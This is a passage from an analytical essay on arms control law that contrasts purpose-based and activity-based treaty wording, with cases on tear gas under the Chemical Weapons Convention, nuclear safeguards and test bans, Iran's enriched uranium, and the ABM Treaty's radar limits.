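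The lawyers Abram Chayes and R. Justin Smith and the biochemist Matthew Meselson replied that June in a paper reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argued that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical and therefore falls under the general purpose criterion. Their example was a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. No industry needs such shells and no police force could use them. Training troops in protective equipment might justify keeping a few, but not a stockpile. The shells would therefore be chemical weapons, and their owner would have to declare and destroy them. On Ledogar's reading, the owner could keep them as long as it never fired them in war.

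Ledogar's reading does give Article I.5 an effect of its own, and lawyers generally assume that every clause in a treaty has one. But the United States had maintained that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not cover tear gas, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith thought the drafters repeated the rule to prevent the same argument about the new treaty. Their reading of the text is better, because that history is enough to explain an otherwise redundant clause and the phrase "temporary incapacitation" is hard to reconcile with Ledogar's reading.

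They also proposed defining law enforcement as action within a state's legal power to enforce its own law, which normally ends at the border unless the neighbouring state consents. Forces under United Nations authority would need specific permission to use toxic chemicals, so a resolution authorising "all necessary means" would not be enough. A state defending itself against an armed attack could not use the exception either, because it is fighting a war rather than enforcing the law. Nor could a government gas its opponents in a civil war by calling them criminals, because a method of warfare could not also count as law enforcement.

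Their test for a method of warfare depends on the target. It prohibits using a toxic chemical against civilians and other noncombatants if the use is meant to advance a specific military objective, and against enemy combatants whatever the purpose. They chose an activity-based rule for combatants because a purpose test would encourage armies to make self-serving claims about their intentions.

The American position started from purpose. *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except in "defensive military modes to save ...". Any use in war requires the president's advance approval (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). The order gives four examples of permitted use, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith tested each against their guidelines.

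| Use listed in the 1975 order | Their view under the convention |
|---|---|
| Controlling riots in areas under American military control, including riots by prisoners of war | Generally permitted, since prisoners are no longer combatants |
| Situations where an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack | Prohibited |
| Rescuing aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas | Permitted in some cases, but never against enemy combatants |
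| Protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitaries | Permitted unless the attackers are combatants in a war |

The ban on tear gas in war is hardest to accept when enemy fighters use civilians as human shields, because tear gas may kill fewer civilians than bullets would. Supporters of the ban answered that stripping the enemy of cover is a military objective, and that gassed civilians will struggle to find shelter from the shooting. The ban may still leave soldiers with only deadlier weapons in a few cases, but an exception for saving lives is easy to extend to other uses. American officials first defended tear gas in Vietnam as a way to spare civilians, and troops later used it to drive enemy fighters out of bunkers.

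Two weeks after the date on the paper, President Bill Clinton told the Senate that the convention ruled out tear gas where combatants and civilians were mixed, including the human shield case and some rescues. The Senate did not accept this. When it approved ratification in 1997, it forbade the president to alter or eliminate the 1975 order and required him to certify that American forces could use riot control agents in certain peacekeeping operations, even against combatants. A 2006 defence law repeated that riot control agents are not chemical weapons. The United States has therefore kept a national purpose-based exception that, by Clinton's account, the treaty does not fully allow.

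### The Moscow theatre siege, 2002

On 23 October 2002 about 40 armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre, placed explosives around the hall and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. Three days later Russian security forces filled the building with an aerosol that made people unconscious, then stormed it and killed the hostage-takers. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. The health minister said it was based on derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid used as an anaesthetic. The government did not publish the exact composition, and doctors treating the survivors did not know which chemical had been used.

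Russia could describe this as law enforcement with some justification, since the police were acting on Russian territory against people committing a serious crime. One objection is that the hostage-takers were fighting for one side in the war in Chechnya. If that made them combatants, Chayes, Meselson and Smith's guidelines would prohibit any use of a toxic chemical against them. But hostage-taking in a theatre far from the front is also an ordinary police matter, and the convention does not explain how to classify an event that is both a police matter and part of a war.

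The choice of chemical is a more serious problem. Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed that police should use only riot control agents, except in executions. A drug that kills more than a tenth of the hostages plainly isn't a riot control agent. But of their proposals, this one has the least support in the treaty's text. The phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control" implies that there are other kinds of law enforcement. The rule that excludes Schedule 1 chemicals would also be unnecessary if everything except riot control agents were already excluded.

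Russia still had to satisfy the condition on types and quantities. In Russia's favour, the hostage-takers might have set off the explosives if they had stayed conscious for another minute. Against it, nobody could control how much each person inhaled in a large hall, and the dose that caused unconsciousness was close to the dose that killed. The condition applies when a government has a genuine purpose but chooses a chemical unsuited to it. No party made a formal complaint under the convention. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling on the right to life, accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had planned the rescue and medical care badly.

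### The decision of 2021

The parties took nineteen years to address the kind of chemical Russia had used. In 2018 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that chemicals acting on the central nervous system are not riot control agents. When used as aerosols, they can have a very low safety margin because they spread unevenly, affect people differently and must act quickly.

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to settle the legal question, but the OPCW's Executive Council put off a draft in March 2020. Russia wanted to define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" first and then amend the convention, according to a Russian document quoted by Dando (2020). Eventually, 52 states co-sponsored the decision (OPCW 2021). The parties adopted it on 1 December 2021, and the American government's *Condition 10(c) Report* gives the vote as 85 to 10. The report adds that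 the United States acted partly because it believed Russia and Iran were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". For these chemicals, the parties replaced a judgement about purpose with a description of an act. After another siege like the one in Moscow, an investigator would need to show only that the police had released one of these chemicals as an aerosol, without deciding whether the rescue had been sincere or the dose reasonable.

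The decision is narrow. It does not cover other ways of delivering the same chemicals or other permitted purposes such as medicine. It does not define "law enforcement" or require states to declare what their police hold. The parties based it on the current state of science and asked the advisory board to keep reviewing the subject.

Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision contradicted the convention and did not name the chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. He was right that the decision contains no list, so states can still dispute borderline cases. But it does not affect farming or pharmaceutical uses, because it restricts only aerosolised use for law enforcement.

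It is less clear whether the understanding binds Russia. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) says it forbids such use. But the parties called it an understanding and did not amend the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, a later agreement on interpretation carries most weight when all the parties share it, and ten of them voted against this one. Others abstained, including the State of Palestine (2021), which said it did so on principle and did not object to the aim. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* suggests that the opponents may not feel constrained. The vote is still good evidence of how most governments that took a position read the words "types and quantities".

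### Riot control agents in Ukraine

The dispute in Ukraine is over tear gas on a battlefield, so the parties have argued mainly about the facts. Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* reports that in May 2024 the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". That November the OPCW (2024) announced that two laboratories had separately found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench.

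In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) also reported CS in grenades from Ukrainian dugouts and in nearby soil and plants. According to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, these samples concerned three alleged incidents in October 2024. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) examined an incident of 28 February 2025 near the village of Mariivka. Ukrainian border guards said they had shot at an approaching drone, which crashed and burned about 50 metres from their dugout. The OPCW team interviewed witnesses, checked the data attached to photographs and messages, and confirmed that the Ukrainian investigators had kept the samples secure. Both grenades from the site contained CS or related compounds.

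None of these visits established who had used the grenades. Ukraine investigated this itself, with technical help from the OPCW, and sent its results to the other parties on 17 November 2026. Quell (2026) writes in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that the inquiry covered a single attack in September 2024. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping the grenade. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* adds that the investigators traced the grenades from a Russian state arms factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front.

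Ukraine reports more than 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, with soldiers needing medical attention in 3,000 of them. No outside body has verified that total, and the OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a handful of sites. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

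Ukraine and Western intelligence agencies say that Russian troops use the gas to force soldiers out of trenches and then fire on them. If this account is true, the practice violates the convention rather than evading it. It is a method of warfare on any reading of Article I.5, and it would not qualify as a defensive use to save lives under the American order. Russia has denied the allegation and has not claimed that the convention allows the practice.

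The old disagreement over tear gas still affects who besides the soldiers is responsible. Ukraine wants to hold to account those who organised the production and supply of the grenades. On Chayes, Meselson and Smith's reading, making tear gas munitions for battlefield use is unlawful before anyone fires one. Ledogar's reading makes production lawful and places the breach at use. Article I also forbids assisting a prohibited act, however, which could cover a supplier who knew the grenades were going to the battlefield.

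## Nuclear treaties: peaceful purposes and the ban on every explosion

Nuclear agreements use both purpose-based and activity-based wording. Supply contracts and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow nuclear work for peaceful purposes, while the main test bans forbid nuclear explosions whatever their purpose. India's 1974 nuclear explosion came under both kinds of wording.

### India's "peaceful nuclear explosion"

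On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India put the yield at 12 kilotons of TNT and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement. India promised in that agreement to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States had sold heavy water for the reactor under a contract with a similar promise. Neither document defined "peaceful" or mentioned explosions.

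India said it had kept both promises. Its government denied any intention of making weapons and said nuclear explosions might be useful for mining and moving earth. The United States had already carried out 27 tests for civil engineering since 1961, and the Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988 for jobs such as sealing runaway gas wells.

Both suppliers had rejected this reading before the test. In November 1970 the United States told India that it would consider any use of the plutonium in an explosive device a breach of the heavy water contract. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that an explosion would make Canada reassess its nuclear cooperation. She declined to say how the agreements would apply to what she called a hypothetical contingency.

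After the test, Canada replied that nobody could distinguish a nuclear explosive made for peaceful purposes from one made for war. It suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States responded more mildly and continued to supply fuel for the power reactors at Tarapur after India promised to use it only there.

India had a stronger legal case than its suppliers acknowledged. A supplier cannot change an agreement by announcing its own interpretation, and Gandhi had not accepted theirs. But Canada was right about the device. A bomb and an excavating charge can have the same design, so an objective test cannot determine the device's purpose, and the only evidence left is whether anyone intends to use it for excavation. India never used a nuclear explosion for engineering. Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and the test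 "not all that peaceful".

India had ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, even a peaceful one. Its engineers therefore had to put the device about 100 metres underground and contain the fallout. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the terms of their own contracts. The group's 1978 guidelines required buyers to rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device.

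### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and allows

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 had already closed the gap for its members, but India had refused to join. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, every other party promises not to manufacture or otherwise acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". These parties cannot use India's argument, because a nuclear charge for digging canals is still an explosive device. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states would instead carry out peaceful explosions for them, but none ever provided this service.

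Purpose still matters under Article II because of the word "manufacture". A finished device is easy to classify, but a government can do years of work before it has one. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 how his government would judge this earlier work. Building a prototype, or a component that has no use outside a nuclear explosive, would count against a state. Enriching uranium or stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would not, as long as inspectors could monitor it. For activities between these two groups, he said, evidence that the purpose was to acquire an explosive device would tend to show non-compliance.

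Article IV puts a purpose test at the centre of the treaty. It protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes", in conformity with Articles I and II. Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It*, point out that the treaty never defines a peaceful purpose. It also never mentions enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that fissions easily, or reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Both are dual use, since they can supply either a power station or a bomb. According to Jonas and Braunstein, the drafters deliberately avoided these words so that countries with and without nuclear weapons could each present the result at home as a victory.

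Some lawyers have tried to read a limit into the article. Eldon Greenberg, whom Jonas and Braunstein quote, proposed presuming that an activity serves a weapons purpose if it carries a great risk of proliferation, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be effectively inspected. A treaty could include such a rule as a *presumption clause*, under which a measurable fact counts as proof of a purpose or danger, either finally or until the state rebuts it. The NPT has no such clause, and two of Greenberg's three conditions are matters of judgement. His proposal is a reasonable way for a government to decide what to export, but it is much less convincing as an account of what the other parties agreed to.

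### Safeguards: accounts in place of intentions

GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) explains that Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and lets inspectors measure the material to check those accounts.

Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, the objective of safeguards is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". With those last words, inspectors do not have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb, the hardest part of a purpose test, because the state has to explain where it went.

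A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for some material lost in manufacture.

| Material | One significant quantity | The IAEA's goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from used fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
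| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

At the end of an accounting period, inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If a physical count finds 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, residue in the pipes or an inaccurate scale, so inspectors compare the difference with the known measurement error. This comparison works well for a small store. At a reprocessing plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, however, an error of one per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA also has to rely on cameras, seals and permanent inspectors.

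The accounts have two other limits. They cover only what a state declares or inspectors discover. In the 1980s, for example, Iraq built up a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors wider access, but each state can choose whether to accept it. The accounts also record where material is, not what its owner plans to do with it. A state can therefore accumulate enough material for several bombs while passing every inspection.

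### Iran's uranium at 60 per cent

Between April 2021 and June 2025, Iran enriched uranium to as much as 60 per cent, and inspectors regularly measured the result. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story, the IAEA's last figure for the stockpile was 440.9 kilograms. If all of it was at the full 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is between ten and eleven significant quantities, at 25 kilograms each, which agrees with the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

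The case for a military purpose starts with the lack of a good peaceful one. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, as JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* notes. Weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent, and most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60 per cent. A few research reactors and producers of medical isotopes have used even higher enrichment than 60 per cent, so The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* is too general when it reports that uranium at 60 per cent has no peaceful purpose. Iran turned about two kilograms of its stock into targets for making isotopes in 2022, but that use cannot explain the other 440 kilograms.

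The NPT, however, sets no limit on enrichment or on the size of a stockpile. By Foster's standard, a stockpile under safeguards was compatible with Article II, and Iran's was under safeguards. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still said that Iran was not building a weapon. That June, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement based on years of inadequate answers about undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites, rather than on its uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

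The evidence best fits the view that Iran wanted the ability to make weapons quickly if it chose to, and the bargaining power that came with it. The treaty does not mention this purpose, and a government could pursue it for years without ordering anyone to manufacture a device. The amount of uranium and its enrichment level strongly suggest that the programme was about more than electricity, but are weak evidence that manufacture had begun.

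The 2015 nuclear deal had avoided the problem by setting numerical limits. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, so a single measurement could establish a breach. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In September 2025 European governments restored earlier Security Council resolutions that ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, even for peaceful purposes. Iran, Russia and China say the restoration had no legal effect.

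Israel and the United States attacked the enrichment plants in June 2025, claiming self-defence at least in part, and the IAEA has been unable to account for the stock since. According to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, described in the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors could not verify the condition or location of the 440.9 kilograms, or of a further 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The Iranian news site Tabnak published a text of the report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), and commented that it does not by itself prove any diversion to weapons.

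Tabnak is right, but Iran's safeguards agreement does not require such proof. Under Article 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted. The state that holds the material therefore bears the consequences of missing information, which would fall on the accuser in a dispute over intentions. The Board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026.

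Iran answers that it did not cause the gap. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November that the loss of knowledge "has a cause", namely the attacks on facilities under safeguards (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). Iran also argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). At the same meeting, Russia and China joined Iran in saying that full inspections must wait until the attacks and threats end.

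Iran's practical complaint is fair, since a precise account of where its uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. Its legal argument is weaker, because the safeguards agreement has no exception for war and requires a special report when an unusual incident affects nuclear material. Castanet's story gives attacks as an example of such an incident. Like the 1963 test ban, the NPT lets a party judge for itself whether it has grounds to withdraw, with three months' notice, but Iran has not withdrawn. If Iran could remain a party and decide alone when inspections were safe enough to resume, it would also be deciding for itself when it had to account for its material.

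### Fuel for submarines

Neither Article II nor Article IV covers non-explosive military uses such as naval reactors. A submarine reactor does not explode, so the NPT does not forbid it, but it may not be peaceful either. Jonas and Braunstein explain that the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military, which would allow some military uses. They argue that American policy should still treat neither naval fuel nor the depleted uranium in armour-piercing shells as peaceful.

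The model safeguards agreement deals with the problem in paragraph 14, whose heading refers to "non-peaceful activities". A state that wants to use nuclear material for a military purpose other than explosives can withdraw it from safeguards. The state must tell the IAEA how much it is withdrawing, promise not to make explosives with it and return it to safeguards once the military use ends. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but it has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified information about it.

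During that period, the IAEA relies on the state's word instead of inspections, even though the material may be suitable for bombs. The submarines that Australia plans to obtain under its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States will use weapons-grade uranium. Australia says the reactors will arrive as sealed units that nobody can open without wrecking the submarine, and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. These precautions are sensible, but paragraph 14 doesn't require them. Brazil, which enriches uranium itself, has also opened talks with the IAEA about fuel for a submarine. No state used the exemption in the agreement's first fifty years, so its limits are untested. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors, and a state in its position could use such plans to justify highly enriched fuel.

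### The test bans

The words of the 1963 treaty, "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion", reappear almost unchanged in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. The two American–Soviet treaties of the 1970s instead limited the size of explosions.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Does purpose matter? | Legal status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | No | In force since 1963; China and France never joined |
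| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear explosive devices, for all but five parties | Not for finished devices; yes for other nuclear work | In force since 1970; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Yes, it covers weapon tests only | In force since 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | Peaceful underground explosions above 150 kilotons | Yes, but the limit is the same | In force since 1990 |
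| CTBT, 1996 | Any nuclear explosion anywhere | No | Not in force |

In 1963 the United States proposed an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped it when the Soviet Union objected. Without the exception, a peaceful purpose could not justify a prohibited explosion, so the parties argued about physical facts. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion called Chagan dug a reservoir in Kazakhstan and sent radioactive dust as far as Japan. The treaty also forbids underground explosions that spread debris beyond the state's borders, so the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet government answered that the explosion had been underground and the leak insignificant.

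Even this wording has an unstated exception. "Any other nuclear explosion" would cover a bomb dropped on an enemy city, but American officials assured the Senate in 1963 that the treaty did not affect the use of nuclear weapons in war. Readers have generally accepted this because the treaty's title and preamble are about testing.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty applied only to weapon tests. Under that treaty alone, a state could have called a larger explosion peaceful and still learned from it how to build a better warhead, so the two governments negotiated the second treaty with the same limit. A group of peaceful charges fired together could total up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that observers could measure each one.

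With a numerical limit, the dispute shifted to how to measure explosions. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing*, arguments over Soviet cheating kept the 1974 treaty stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site carries those waves more efficiently than the ground in Nevada, so a formula based on American tests could make a lawful explosion appear to exceed the limit. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Both treaties came into force two years later.

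### What counts as an explosion

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, so the main dispute over it concerns the word "explosion", which the treaty does not define. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers had suggested allowing small tests, with limits ranging from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tons. In August 1995 France and the United States supported a ban with no permitted yield, and the other nuclear powers later accepted it. Under the resulting understanding, which diplomats call the *zero-yield* reading, the ban covers any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, "whether for weapons or peaceful purposes" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

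In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that may split others. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. One initial fission then leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* generations, counting only the latest generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction is *subcritical* and dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, which is ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the reaction is *supercritical* and grows. When *k* is 2, the eightieth generation alone contains about 10²⁴ fissions, enough for an explosion of several kilotons.

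The name "zero-yield" is therefore slightly misleading, because the limit depends on the kind of reaction, not the amount of energy released. A subcritical experiment uses chemical explosives to compress plutonium and releases a little nuclear energy, but the United States regards it as lawful because the reaction cannot sustain itself. It also regards laser fusion as lawful. In December 2022 an American laboratory used lasers to make a fuel pellet release about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, equal to roughly three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. A supercritical weapons experiment could release less energy than that and still violate the ban.

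This makes the rule precise for physicists but very hard to check from outside. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert interviewed in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), thinks China and Russia may believe that the missing definition permits small chain reactions. The negotiating history contradicts that reading. But a state that wanted to exploit the gap could point out that the agreed understanding is not in the treaty's text, and that the Vienna Convention gives the text priority over the drafting record.

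In 1996, China gave up the exception it wanted for peaceful explosions in return for one purpose-based concession, a clause in Article VIII that lets any party ask a review conference to consider permitting such explosions. The conference could recommend this only by consensus, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty.

### A treaty that is signed but not in force

The CTBT cannot come into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Of these, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the treaty gained its 179th ratification in 2026 and that Russia blames the United States for the delay. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive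 Testing and the CTBT* (2026) counts 187 signatories.

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. According to the Arms Control Association, the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated in 2016 that a test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban treaty. The duty ends once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join, and in 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. It did not withdraw the US signature, so the United States is probably still bound, but this is open to argument. The large nuclear powers also have voluntary moratoria on testing, which any of them can end.

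### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Listeners disagreed about whether Trump meant explosive tests or missile tests. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, and no test ban covers such tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

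Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, gave a different explanation in a February 2026 speech, which appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that Trump had been referring to "yield-producing" tests by Russia and China. He said that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, and that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said that China had hidden its work by *decoupling*, which means setting off a device in a large cavity that muffles the shock.

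Liang reports that a Chinese spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. Because China denied the act rather than arguing that the treaty allowed it, the dispute is about evidence.

The public evidence is thin. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the organisation that monitors the test ban first said it had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. After an American official gave the time and a magnitude of 2.75, the organisation confirmed that its stations had picked up two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. The events were far smaller than the explosions its network can reliably detect, which are about 500 tons and above, and it could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake,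 and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. As of 17 February, no other government had confirmed the charge (PISM, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026).

Decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, could explain a weak signal. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific study, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. For hard rock like that at China's test site, the study put the factor at 20 to 40, so a 200-ton explosion would look like one of five to ten tons. According to the study, a state would have trouble predicting how well its own cavity would work, and undetected tests below 100 tons would be useful mainly for safety checks and simple low-yield designs. Some tests could therefore escape detection, but a state could not develop a large modern warhead with them.

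On-site inspections could help settle such a case, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force. The American government is accusing China and Russia of violating the strict reading of a ban that the United States has not ratified. If testing on "an equal basis" means doing what it says they did, American tests would violate that reading too.

So far, the United States' announced experiments have stayed within the rule. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Russia says it would respond in proportion if another country tested. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in an interview that it was "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni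 nucleare la nivel global* (November 2026). When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

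## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: listed activities with exceptions by purpose

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited weapons for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. Both governments had concluded that if one side built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it, so they agreed to leave most of their territory undefended. Drafting was difficult because a radar able to guide an interceptor may also be useful for watching aircraft, satellites or distant missile launches. The drafters mostly used activity-based wording, with limits on numbers, places and sizes, but they allowed some large radars because of their purpose.

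### What the treaty listed and where it allowed it

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An interceptor or radar counts if a party built and deployed it "for an ABM role", which is a purpose test, or if it is of a type "tested in an ABM mode". The second test works like a presumption clause, because once a party has tested an air-defence missile against a target that flies like a strategic warhead, every missile of that type is an ABM interceptor, whatever its stated purpose.

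Article III banned all deployment except at two sites in each country, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose Grand Forks in North Dakota, but Congress soon shut that site down.

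Under Article V, the parties could not "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges. The ban on mobile systems began at development because a country that had perfected one could quickly deploy it across its territory. American officials told the Senate in 1972 that "develop" began when a prototype left the laboratory for field tests. Satellites could detect field tests, and the treaty relied on satellites and other remote sensors for verification instead of inspections.

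The treaty does not define "deploy", and in 1987 the United States accused the Soviet Union of illegally deploying ABM radars near a factory at Gomel. American inspectors found dismantled parts. The charge was weak because a dismantled radar cannot guide anything, but the Soviet government destroyed the parts anyway.

### The rules on large radars

The treaty sets its most detailed rules for radars because a large one takes years to build, so its construction gives early notice that a country may be preparing a nationwide defence. Article VI(b) allows each party to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward can detect approaching missiles but is poorly placed to help interceptors defend the interior.

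The two delegations added a limit on size in Agreed Statement F, one of the notes in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). It covers *phased-array* radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The measure is a radar's *potential*:

potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

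The limit on a radar's potential, which is its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, is three million. A radar that emits an average of 10,000 watts through an antenna of 300 square metres is exactly at the limit. The figure comes from the smaller of the two large radars that the United States was building at Grand Forks. The State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon that radars above a certain potential had an inherent capacity for ABM use, even if their owner had deployed them for air defence or air traffic control.

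The limit itself does not refer to purpose, but Statement F exempts radars that the treaty permits elsewhere and radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" or for verification. Whether a new phased-array radar could exceed the limit therefore depended on its use.

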